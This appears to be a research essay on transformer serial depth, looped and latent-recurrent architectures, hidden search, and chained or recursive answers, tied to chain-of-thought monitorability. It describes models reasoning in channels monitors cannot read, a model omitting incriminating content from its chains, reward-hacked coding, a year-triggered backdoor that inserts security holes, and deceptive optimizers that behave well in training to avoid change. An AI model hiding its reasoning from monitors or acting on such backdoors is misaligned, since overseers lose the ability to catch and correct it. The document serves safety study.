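Some recurrent models are much shallower than they look. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, updates its hidden state by a linear rule. Two linear updates combine into one, so a circuit can combine them in pairs, and its depth grows with the logarithm of the text length. DeltaNets, which Kimi-K3 uses, have a similar shortcut with a somewhat larger overhead. Redwood Research still considers Kimi-K3's extra depth somewhat concerning.

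A looped transformer stays within its limit only if later loops can't pass information to earlier ones. They can do so if the model saves memory by reusing slots in the cache that stores past tokens' keys and values. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but has only five slots, so loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored. When the model processes the next token, loop 1 reads what loop 6 computed for the previous one. The path can then continue through five more loops to loop 6 and return to loop 1 at the following token. Each token still gets only ten loops, but after 1,000 tokens the longest opaque path is about 5,000 loops long.

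### Writing tokens while passing vectors

A model can also write an ordinary chain of thought and pass hidden vectors alongside it. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine each new token's embedding e with the final vector h from the previous position. The next input is

(Wᴴh) ⊙ σ(Wᴳe)

where Wᴴ and Wᴳ are learned matrices, σ squeezes each entry to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The token thus controls how much of each entry gets through. This adds less than 1 per cent to the cost of writing a token. Models with a billion parameters matched or came close to standard ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and often wrote shorter reasoning.

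Wang and colleagues point out that their design does not make the whole computation deeper. Writing 1,000 tokens with 64 layers gives a serial depth of up to 64,000 layers with or without the extra vectors. In a standard transformer, a path that long must pass through written tokens, but the extra vectors let it avoid all of them, which raises the opaque serial depth a thousandfold.

There is some evidence that these models use little of this depth. To train them in parallel, Wang and colleagues run the same text through the network several times, and each extra pass carries the feedback one token further. Passes beyond the third hardly changed the vectors or the quality of the predictions, so on ordinary text, chains of feedback longer than two tokens made almost no difference. Training on problems that reward long hidden reasoning could change this.

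Developers have a commercial reason to keep trying such designs. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which every layer can read the outputs of the same and deeper layers at the previous token. With four billion parameters, this design raised average accuracy on 17 benchmarks from 45.1 to 47.0 per cent and used only about 1.1 per cent more computation per token written. The paper compares it with about ten other recent designs that pass hidden states from one token to the next.

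### OpenAI's Astra

The question became public in early September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, when The Information reported that Astra used "recurrent depth", another name for looping (Fortune, 2026). The report alarmed safety researchers because more of the model's reasoning might happen where nobody could read it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph in its frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

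OpenAI found that monitors could follow Astra's reasoning less well than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, stated that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. A second model read Astra's chains and answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether it had cheated on a coding task. For most chain lengths, this second model did worse with Astra's chains than with Sol's.

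Most of the gap came from Astra writing shorter and less informative chains, some of them empty. When OpenAI compared long chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in three of the test settings but remained in two others. A monitor given only the actions did better with Astra than with Sol.

Astra was also much better than Sol at following instructions about how to write its chain of thought, such as alternating upper and lower case throughout. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not cause this difference, but it does not rule them out as a cause of the shorter chains. Pachocki has said that monitoring is getting harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

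Outsiders can only guess how much depth contributed to the fall in monitorability. Redwood Research thinks Astra may be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's earlier models, and that this may be a significant reason for the fall. One guess, in the post on Astra's architecture, is that the model runs three or four loops. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, suspects The Information may have misunderstood the method. He adds that looping hides computation only as ordinary layers do, so a larger model would have the same effect.

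Pachocki's statement is also ambiguous. It rules out the hidden paths that shared caches can create if it refers to the longest path between written tokens, but not if it refers only to the layers that process each token. Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that the statement would also be true of a model with an adjustable number of loops if OpenAI has set that number low for now.

More loops might not be worth the extra compute. According to the post, the 2025 research model Huginn was trained with an average of 32 loops and could run 64, but the largest published looped model, Loopie, uses only two.

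## How much search do trained models carry out without writing it down?

Trained models usually search far less deeply in one forward pass than their number of layers would allow. On a puzzle that requires looking ahead, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 managed about seven steps without written reasoning. A small network managed three steps, and giving it four times as many layers did not help.

### Picking a branch without exploring it

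The puzzle uses a star graph, which has a centre and several branches of equal length. Suppose the centre is 4 and the branches are 4–7–2–9 and 4–1–8–5. The model receives the centre, a target and the edges in random order (8–5, 4–7, 2–9, 1–8, 7–2, 4–1). It has to name the first node on the way to the target. If the target is 5, which is three steps from the centre, the answer is 1. Nodes 7 and 1 look alike from the centre, so to do better than guessing, the model has to trace a branch, for example from 5 back to 8 and then to 1.

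Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, reported that transformers failed completely at this kind of task. They trained networks to write the whole path: 4, 1, 8, 5. During ordinary training, a network predicts each token from the correct tokens before it. Given the 1, it can find the 8 by looking up the next edge, and the 5 in the same way. Only the first choice requires planning. Training on the later nodes could have led the network to trace the path back from the target and reverse it, but edge lookup already predicts those nodes, so they provide no further training signal.

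Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. At test time, the network picks a branch at random and follows it to the end. More data doesn't help, because the shortcut works on any number of training examples. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) repeats the experiment on star graphs of several sizes and again reports results no better than chance.

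In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed the shortcut by asking models only for the first node. They trained each model on graphs of a single depth, with no help on the intermediate steps. The table shows the greatest depth at which each model did better than guessing.

| Model | How it learned the task | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 8 layers | 100,000 graphs, from scratch | 3 |
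| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Instructions only | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three examples in the prompt | 7 |

Larger models handled many branches much better. The small transformer failed with ten branches even at three steps, while all the fine-tuned language models succeeded. Size helped much less with deeper searches. Versions of the small transformer with 16 or 32 layers, more attention heads or longer vectors all failed at four steps.

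The numbers for the largest models are less certain. GPT-4o had only 100 training graphs, because training it is expensive, and it might have learned to search more than five steps with more data. Qwen3-32B learned five-step graphs with four or five branches but not with two, three or ten, which suggests that a training run's success depends partly on luck.

GPT-5.4 also had no sharp limit. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its average score with examples fell from 0.99 at four steps to 0.82 at five and 0.63 at six. Without examples, it scored 0.19 at six steps and beat guessing for every number of branches. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis still count this six-step result without examples as a failure, because they require a result that guessing would produce less than once in 100,000 tries, and they had only 100 test graphs for each number of branches.

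### Discovering a method and executing it

The small transformer first learned to output any neighbour of the centre, which is no better than guessing. Its accuracy then either jumped to almost 100 per cent or stayed flat while it memorised its training graphs.

The flat stretch is hard to leave because training on final answers doesn't reward partial progress. A network that traces half the path back from the target predicts the first node no more accurately than one that traces none of it. Learning the parity of an unknown set of bits is hard for a similar reason.

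A model that has learned the method can apply it to deeper graphs than it was trained on. Language models trained on five-step graphs beat guessing on graphs of up to eight steps, although no model learned anything when trained directly on six, seven or eight. On deeper graphs, their wrong answers were often nodes on the correct branch but too far from the centre. For Qwen2.5-7B, 95 per cent of errors were like this, as if the model had traced back from the target and stopped too soon.

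Xu, Jettkant and Ruis therefore distinguish between discovering a strategy and executing it. Two further experiments support the distinction. In one, the training examples listed every node from the target back to the first step, and the models wrote these nodes out before answering. All four Qwen models learned this within about 20 training updates and then almost perfectly solved graphs of 20 steps, the greatest depth tested.

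In the other experiment, the researchers taught the small transformer to write out the steps, then removed them from the training examples one at a time. With two branches, it learned to solve six-step graphs without writing anything, twice the depth it had reached when trained only on final answers. The same eight layers could therefore carry out a deeper search than that training had produced. With three or more branches, though, the model still failed beyond three steps.

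Mixing easy and hard problems can also help a network learn the method. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov, Pawar and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on graphs in which the goal was one to 20 steps away, with each distance equally common. The network learned to name the next node on the way to the goal almost perfectly at every distance. It could learn to look one step ahead on the easy graphs and then extend the same method to the harder ones.

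The training data has to contain the right mix of search depths. In randomly generated graphs, most goals were only one or two steps away, and a network trained on them did poorly on deeper goals. A network trained on depths up to 12 also handled depths 13 and 14, but nothing deeper.

To find out what the network had learned, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and traced which ones affected the answer. They found a version of the doubling method for almost all the examples they examined. The network often merged smaller sets of reachable nodes than it could have, probably because it had more layers than its training graphs required.

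Saparov and colleagues' success doesn't prove that mixing depths was the decisive change, because the two studies differ in other ways too. Saparov and colleagues trained on 883 million examples, almost 9,000 times as many as Xu, Jettkant and Ruis gave their small transformer, and used a network that could attend in both directions.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that the choice of training graphs matters. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine which nodes are connected in graphs with a diameter of up to 3ᴸ, which is nine for two layers. Training on graphs within this limit pushes the network towards the correct algorithm, while training on graphs beyond it pushes the network towards a crude rule based on how many edges each node has. In experiments, standard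 transformers also learned the exact algorithm once the graphs beyond the limit were removed from the training data.

Larger graphs remain a problem even with a good mixture. Saparov and colleagues found that eight-layer networks became less likely to learn the task as the maximum graph size grew, and that larger networks needed about as many examples as smaller ones. Networks that wrote out a depth-first search needed only three layers, but larger graphs were also harder for them to learn.

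### Look-ahead in a chess network

In chess, training has produced look-ahead even though nobody designed the training examples to teach it. The chess program Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a tree search, but the network also plays strongly without the search, choosing each move in one forward pass. The most studied version of the network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

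In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this network on about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve but a weaker network could not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate. A network that looks ahead should represent the rook's move, the third in the sequence, when it chooses the first.

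The researchers ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied the vector for one square from that run into the run on the original position. Replacing the vector for the square where the third move would land often made the network worse at choosing the first move. In layer 10, the average effect was large enough to lower the probability of the correct move from 50 to 13 per cent. Replacing the vector for most other squares had a much smaller effect.

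They also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting just one of this head's attention weights to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the third move's square from the network's vectors. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

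*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The probe was much less accurate for the seventh move, which seems to be close to the network's limit. Jenner and colleagues had tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz used puzzles with two good lines and found that disrupting the squares involved in one often made the network switch to the other. This is evidence of a small search, though the effects varied greatly with the type of position.

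The network's final move does not always show what it has computed. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. In 97 per cent of these, the network's estimate of winning chances favoured the correct move.

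The later layers tended to replace sacrifices with safer moves. When the researchers weakened this preference inside the network, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. Counting only correct answers would therefore have understated how much the network looks ahead.

Leela may have learned to look ahead because it was trained to predict which moves a tree search would favour, over huge numbers of positions of varying difficulty. This training gives much richer feedback than training on the final answers to star graphs of one depth. It suggests that one way to build search into a forward pass is to run the search outside the network and train the network to imitate its results.

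### How far ahead language models plan

Similar probes on language models have detected lookahead over fewer steps. *Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studied two seven-billion-parameter models on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. After fine-tuning, the models solved about 60 per cent of the hardest puzzles, which take six steps. When they planned successfully, their middle and upper layers held some information about a few later steps, but the probes were less accurate for more distant steps.

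In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe could read the final answer from a model's internal vectors while the model was still writing its chain of thought. They used Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on their 12 tasks. For parity, the probe did no better than guessing on the smaller model until the model had counted the last digit, when the probe's accuracy rose above 90 per cent. For a path problem, the probe could find the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or cycle. On easier tasks, early vectors contained a rough indication of the answer.

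These results show that the models did little hidden planning, but not that they were incapable of it. A model that is about to write out its steps doesn't need to compute the answer in advance. A probe can also miss information stored in a form it can't read.

### How many minutes of human work?

Star graphs and Blocksworld are artificial tasks, and many real questions mix search with knowledge and calculation. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) measures how difficult a question a model can answer without a chain of thought, where difficulty is the time a person would need. Its 43 benchmarks cover mathematics, programming, knowledge, tool use and safety-related questions. The study tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, with prompts and output formats that kept them from writing out reasoning before answering.

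For each model, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts its success rate from the human time, then found the time at which the predicted rate is 50 per cent. For GPT-5.5, this was about three minutes. Across models, the figure doubled every 373 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 167 to 691 days. An earlier study found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with a chain of thought. The two trends separated after GPT-4, because most of the later progress came from written reasoning.

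Some benchmarks already had human times. For others, the researchers ran small trials in which people could use a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after seeing examples of real times. Using only the questions with measured times gives a similar doubling time of 349 days, but the interval widens to 166–1,883 days.

As a check on these estimates, Ward and colleagues measured each question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to answer it correctly in eight attempts. Without writing any reasoning tokens, GPT-5.5 could answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500. The doubling time was 437 days, with a narrower interval of 341 to 571 days.

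A task that takes a person three minutes may involve much less than three minutes of search, because the person may spend most of that time recalling a formula or doing arithmetic, which a network can do quickly or in parallel. Some of the benchmarks also include factual questions, where a model may recall the answer without searching. On the other hand, reasoning models don't normally answer at once, and better prompts might raise their scores, as filler tokens do on some arithmetic problems. Ward and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds on hidden reasoning.

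*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a much higher but very imprecise estimate for a later model. The central estimates from its four versions of the calculation range from 23 minutes to 12.5 hours, compared with three minutes for GPT-5.5. Ward and colleagues' trend would have reached only about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

The estimates for Astra vary so much because its success rate falls slowly as questions take people longer to answer. In one version, questions have to take about 220 times as long for the rate to drop from 80 to 50 per cent. The estimates therefore depend heavily on the longest questions, and in Ward and colleagues' main analysis only one benchmark has questions that take people more than half an hour. The question length at which Astra succeeds 80 per cent of the time varies less, staying between about 40 seconds and two minutes in every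 version.

The Astra test also used a different system prompt, which helped the model answer without written reasoning, so some of the gain over GPT-5.5 may come from the prompt. Even so, given the jump, the limits measured on star graphs with GPT-5.4 may not hold for newer models.

### Measured depth and possible depth

Ma and Sojoudi's formula gives a look-ahead horizon of 1 + 2^(k−3) steps for k layers. The table compares this horizon with what trained networks achieved on search problems.

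| Network | Layers | Steps achieved | Horizon by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, small transformer | 8 | 3 | 33 |
| The same with more layers | 32 | 3 | about 540 million |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on five steps | 64 | 8 | more than 10¹⁸ |
| Saparov and colleagues | 6 | 20 | 9 |

The formula describes what one construction can do and is not an upper limit. The last row shows that Saparov and colleagues' network went further, perhaps because it could attend in both directions. Ye and colleagues' construction for a related problem reaches 3⁶ = 729 steps with six layers.

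The formula also assumes vectors with about 19 entries per node, so even a nine-node star graph would need 171 entries. The small transformer had only 128, but the versions with 256 and 512 did no better at four steps, so vector size was not the main obstacle.

The direct method follows one link per layer and needs little width. The small transformer's attention patterns suggest that it used something like this method. After training on examples with the steps gradually removed, it solved six-step graphs but not seven-step ones, which is close to the method's limit for eight layers. The 64 layers of Qwen3-32B should allow around 60 steps, far more than the eight it managed, though the model probably needs some layers to read the prompt and form its output.

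In another experiment, trained networks used several layers for each step. In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) trained networks to predict rows of 20 black or white cells, in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its four nearest neighbours. Predicting one step ahead took two layers, two steps took four layers, three steps took seven, and four steps took ten.

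In principle, a network could skip steps by combining the rule with itself, but the table of cases grows quickly. The rule for one step has 32 cases, the rule for two steps has 512, and the rule for four has 131,072. A network that instead applies the rule one step at a time needs more layers for each additional step.

The number of layers did not limit these models on star graphs, since their measured search depth fell short of what their layers allowed. Training on final answers did not produce search methods that the networks had enough layers to carry out, and adding layers did not fix this. A model's layer count, or its opaque serial depth, can therefore greatly overstate how far ahead it searches.

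Xu, Jettkant and Ruis conclude that models may have to write out complex plans, which would make it easier to monitor their reasoning. Evidence supports this for models whose training rewards only the right answer to hard problems. The evidence is weaker for models that see easier versions of the same problem, learn to imitate a search, or practise with written steps that are gradually removed. Ordinary training data contains easy and hard versions of many problems, so a large model might learn deeper searches without anyone intending it.

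Star graphs are also an unusually hard test, because no branch looks more promising than another until the search reaches the end of a branch. In most real planning problems, a half-finished plan shows signs of whether it will work. A model could learn to use those signs to find good plans with much less search, and could also learn from partial success during training.

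## Does a limit on each answer still hold when answers are chained?

A cap on each answer limits a series of answers only if little information passes from one answer to the next. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes what the model reads at each step as a function of everything written so far. The function may return the whole text, the last few thousand tokens, a summary or nothing.

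The table applies when each answer takes one or a few forward passes and the number of answers is polynomial in n, the length of the original question.

| What passes to the next answer | Problems the series can solve | Can it find paths in any directed graph? |
|---|---|---|
| The full text | Exactly P | Yes |
| A note of about log n bits | Exactly L | Only if L = NL |
| Nothing, with a vote at the end | Only problems in TC0 | Only if TC0 = NL |

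### Passing on the full text

Suppose a model may write at most 1,000 tokens per answer, and each new question repeats the original question and everything the model has written since. The model's next token depends only on the text it is given, which is the same as it would be partway through a longer chain of thought, so the model continues where it stopped. In general, m answers of T tokens are equivalent to one chain of about mT tokens, so a thousand of these capped answers amount to a chain of a million tokens.

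Merrill and Sabharwal simulate a Turing machine using one token for each step, so a series of polynomially many answers can solve every problem in P, even if each answer is a single token. The series can't solve problems outside P, because all the answers together are still a chain of thought of polynomial length.

In the running example, the edges are 3→8, 1→3 and 8→5, and the question is whether a path leads from 1 to 5. With one token per answer, the model answers 3, then 8, then 5. For a graph with 1,024 nodes, a depth-first search takes at most 2,046 one-token answers.

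This works only if the later questions include the earlier reasoning. If the software keeps only the final answers, the model has to redo any work whose result isn't in them.

### Passing on a short note

Now suppose each question contains the original input and a note from the previous answer. The note has at most c × log₂ n bits, for some constant c, and each answer replaces it with a new one. For an input of a million tokens, 60 bits are enough for three pointers to places in the text. Polynomially many such answers can solve exactly the problems in L, which are those a machine can solve with logarithmic memory.

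A machine with logarithmic memory can simulate the series of answers, so the series solves no problem outside L. The machine stores the current note and a count of the answers so far. Writing a note takes about log n tokens, and a chain of thought that short stays within TC0, which is contained in L. The machine can therefore compute the next note in logarithmic memory, erase its working and the old note, and continue.

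The converse requires the model to imitate any machine with logarithmic memory. In 1972 Juris Hartmanis showed that such a machine needs only a fixed number of states and a fixed number of pointers into the input, each moving at most one place per step. The note records the state and the pointers. In each answer, attention heads fetch the symbols at the pointers, the feedforward stage looks up the machine's next step, and the model writes the updated note. This uses the same idealised attention as Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. A machine that eventually stops does so within polynomially many steps, because it has only polynomially many combinations of state and pointer positions.

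Asking more questions doesn't raise this limit. There are only about nᶜ different notes, and a model that chooses its tokens deterministically will repeat the same cycle of notes once it receives the same note twice.

In a graph where each node has at most one exit, a note such as "at node 8 after 2 steps" is enough to continue the search. With several exits, the usual search must also record which nodes it has visited. That takes one bit per node, or 1,024 bits for 1,024 nodes, while the name of the current node takes only 10. No one knows whether a cleverer method could manage with about log n bits for n nodes, which is the open question of whether L equals NL. Omer Reingold proved in 2005 that such a method exists if every edge runs both ways.

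A slightly longer note is enough for any directed graph if the number of answers is unlimited. Walter Savitch's 1970 method checks for a path of up to 1,024 edges by trying every possible midpoint and checking each half the same way, ten levels deep. A note of about 300 bits can hold the start, midpoint and end at every level. But the search may take 10³³ checks, whereas a model that can carry 1,024 bits needs only a few thousand answers.

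### Passing on nothing and taking a vote

If a model answers the same question many times independently and software picks the most common answer, the whole procedure is still a shallow circuit. It has many copies of the circuit for one answer, side by side, with one layer of gates on top to count the votes. It stays in TC0 if there are polynomially many answers, each with a fixed number of tokens. The same is true if the software picks the best answer by a shallow check, such as whether every step of a proposed path is an edge.

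Models usually choose their tokens at random, so the attempts differ. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Let Me Think!* that this randomness doesn't help. Suppose the vote were right slightly more than half the time on every input of a given length. Repeating it polynomially many times would make an error on any one input so unlikely that some list of random choices would work for all of them. Building that list into the circuit would remove the need for randomness.

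The theorem is about undirected graphs in which the start is connected to exactly one of two targets. Unless TC0 contains L, there are graphs on which a vote among polynomially many fixed-length chains does hardly better than random guessing. A single chain of polynomial length always finds the right target.

They also analyse a simplified model in which each step of a chain looks up the neighbours of one node. The input is two separate paths of 100 nodes each, with random labels. A chain with 99 lookups can follow the path from the start to its end. A chain with at most 49 lookups must leave a gap at the same place in both paths, and swapping the parts beyond the gap would change the answer without changing the result of any lookup. Each of these shorter chains is therefore right exactly half the time, and voting over any number of them does not improve on that.

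Letting the copies exchange messages is more useful. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, split an input among several copies of a model with unique hard attention. To find the parity of 1,024 bits, 32 copies can each handle 32 bits and then combine their results in pairs, which takes about 37 steps in sequence instead of 1,024. The total number of steps across all copies still grows in proportion to the input. If the number of messages stays constant as the input grows, a single copy with a fixed-length chain can do the same task. Splitting the input doesn't speed up some tasks, such as a chain of lookups ("Who is the friend of Anna's boss?") when the copies hold different facts, because each lookup depends on the result of the previous one.

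### Passing on a summary

Many systems periodically replace earlier text with a summary, as Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku solver did. Brösamle and Eckstein also proved that a transformer working this way can simulate a Turing machine that takes t steps and uses s memory cells. The transformer writes a total of about t tokens plus the length of the input, in segments of about s tokens that each end with a summary or the final answer.

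How often the model writes a summary affects how many tokens it needs per step. Suppose a machine uses 1,000 cells and a summary takes 1,000 tokens. Summarizing after every 10 steps takes about 100 tokens per step. Summarizing after every 1,000 steps takes two tokens per step, and the text in view never exceeds 3,000 tokens. In Brösamle and Eckstein's construction, the model therefore writes each new summary after a number of steps proportional to the length of the last one.

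Summaries also allow a smaller network, because its depth and width grow with the logarithm of the machine's memory use rather than of its running time. For a computation that uses 1,000 memory cells and takes a billion steps, those base-2 logarithms are about 10 and 30.

With enough segments, the amount of text a model can read at once limits its memory but not its running time. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that if s is at least the input length, a model that can write any number of tokens but read only the last s solves exactly the problems that can be solved with about s memory cells. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, showed that no other way of trimming or rewriting a single text does better.

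A model that can write any number of summaries, each of polynomial length, can therefore solve everything in PSPACE, including satisfiability and planning with hidden states. For a formula with 100 variables, the summary can contain the formula and the current assignment of true and false values. Each answer checks that assignment and moves on to the next. This could take about 10³⁰ answers. If the number of answers is also polynomial, the chain can solve only problems in P.

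In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to erase finished reasoning and keep only its result. The task was to decide whether logical formulas of the form "for some x, for every y" are true, which is a PSPACE-complete problem. With ten variables, erasing reduced the longest text from 151,661 tokens to 649. The transformer that erased its reasoning solved every test formula of that size, while one with an ordinary chain of thought got 73 per cent right.

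### Answers that call further answers

A model can also pause partway through an answer, run a fresh copy of itself on a smaller problem, and continue once it has the result. To find the output of gate 9 in a circuit, it might run copies to find the outputs of gates 4 and 7, and those copies might run others for earlier gates. Each copy's input needs to include only the circuit, the name of one gate and a few results.

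This arrangement can evaluate any circuit, a P-complete problem, even though only a gate's name passes down and a single bit passes back up. This is consistent with the limit for short notes because the software stores all the unfinished answers. A limit on carried information has to count everything stored between answers, including what the model can't currently see.

For recursive models, Yang and colleagues proved that a computation of T steps needs only the input and about log T extra tokens in context at any time. If each call can hold a text of polynomial length and the number of calls is unlimited, these models can solve every problem in EXPTIME, including perfect play in generalised chess. More elaborate arrangements of tools and agents can't exceed this if each call has the same limit on text and the tools aren't too powerful.

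In a circuit with 50 levels and two gates on each level, where each gate reads both gates on the level below, the number of calls doubles at every level and reaches about 10¹⁵. If the system saves each result in a table, it has to evaluate only 100 gates.

Small models can learn to work this way. Yang and colleagues trained networks to copy a solver's search in 4 × 4 Go, then tested them on positions that needed longer searches than those in training. The recursive network reproduced the full search in 38.5 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent for one using an ordinary chain of thought.

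### Capping a call and capping a system

The limit still holds for each call, but the computation as a whole can be much longer. The large circuit that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use for a single answer can also describe a series of answers, with a wire wherever an output reaches a later input. This can happen when a user pastes a plan into a new conversation, when an agent saves notes in a file for later use, or when black-box memory carries forward vectors that people can't read.

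A file that persists between calls can remove the limit, even if each call sees very little of it. Suppose each call reads one entry in the file, changes it, and passes on a short note that includes its place in the file. The file then serves as a Turing machine's tape, and polynomially many calls can solve every problem in P. Clearing the conversation between calls makes no difference if the file remains.

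Long chains of capped calls already work on simple tasks. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, this takes 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved this version using a separate call for each move. The arrangement of the discs, which determines the remaining moves, fits in 32 bits.

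The main difficulty was reliability. If each move had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, a million moves would contain about 1,000 errors. The system therefore asked for each move several times and accepted an answer only when it was far enough ahead in the vote. If errors are independent, a majority vote of five would reduce the chance of a wrong move to about 1 in 100 million. Voting can make a long chain of dependent steps reliable, but it can't replace the chain. The puzzle is a weak test of search, though, because a simple rule gives every move.

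A model's outputs can also affect its later answers through training, though more slowly. Mirtaheri and colleagues had a small model attempt 500,000 path problems, kept the attempts that contained a valid path, and trained the model on them. After four rounds, the model wrote a valid path for 92 per cent of problems, up from 21 per cent. Its chains of thought also became longer, but accuracy rose at every fixed limit on their length. Earlier answers therefore improved later ones even under a cap on each answer, although the new questions contained no earlier text.

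To cap the whole system's compute, a developer would have to limit the number of calls as well as the length of each one, and track what the calls save to files, memory and training data.

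## Can a network pursue a goal without searching when it answers?

Suppose a cap really did stop a network from searching. One might then hope that the network could not pursue a goal its developers never intended. This hope rests on four premises:

1. A hidden goal is dangerous only if the network plans for it.
2. To plan, a network must search through possible actions while it is answering.
3. That search takes many serial steps.
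4. A per-answer compute bound takes those steps away.

The third premise is false for searches that fit in a fixed number of layers, and the fourth is false if enough information passes from one answer to the next. The second has had less scrutiny. If it is false, a network could act on a plan without searching, and a cap on search would not prevent that.

### Goals with and without search

The link between goals and search goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The definition depends on how a system works, not on its effects. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and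 the cap does none.

Training is an optimiser too, because it searches through settings of the weights. It may produce a network that is itself an optimiser, with a different objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and either would earn the same score in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door. They worry most about a network that has the wrong objective but behaves well during training so that training will not change it.

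Hubinger and colleagues do not claim the second premise. They write in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent but unsafe behaviour. Their own example gives a reason to doubt that it is necessary, since in an open room an agent could pursue the wrong goal by following the rule "turn towards the nearest red thing", without comparing any plans.

The first premise is doubtful too, because a network can do harm in response to a cue in its prompt. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Carrying it out takes no planning, because checking the year takes a single comparison. The researchers trained the behaviour in deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that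 it would arise by itself.

### Would the fastest program have time to deceive?

A speed prior is a preference for programs that run in few steps. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 2002 as part of a theory of prediction, and AI safety researchers later hoped that building it into training would prevent deception. A deceptive program has to do the same task as an honest one, but it must first work out whether anyone is watching and what they want to see, so the prior would penalize it for the extra steps.

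A preference for short programs could have the opposite effect. A very short program might contain only a general search procedure and a simple goal, and work out everything else each time it runs, including the need to please its developers. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a penalty on length to favour optimisers and a penalty on running time to disfavour them. They also conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit for a problem can be an optimiser, though they call this speculative.

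The main argument against this kind of conjecture uses tasks that involve learning. Suppose each task is to label a new picture, given some labelled ones. With enough of these tasks, storing a separate solution for each takes more gates than a single learning procedure. The smallest circuit would then search for a program that fits the labelled pictures, and run it. But the fastest search might find short programs rather than fast ones, so even the smallest circuit could run a program with the dangers of short programs.

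The formal version assumes that the smallest circuit for some set of tasks works this way, and that it finds a deceptive program for at least one of them. The proof then combines the tasks into one big task that begins by drawing one of them at random. The average score on the big task is the same as the average over the set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both, and it deceives whenever the draw picks a task for which it finds a deceptive program. The proof would work equally well with any other property in place of deception, so it gives no independent reason to expect deception. The conclusion depends on the two assumptions, which are only plausible guesses.

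Sceptics reply that the fastest circuit might skip the learning and instead identify the task and run a ready-made solution. A table of solutions takes many gates but few layers, so this reply is weak if the circuit must use as few gates as possible, and much stronger if it must use as few layers as possible. Limiting layers is the closer analogue of a cap on serial steps.

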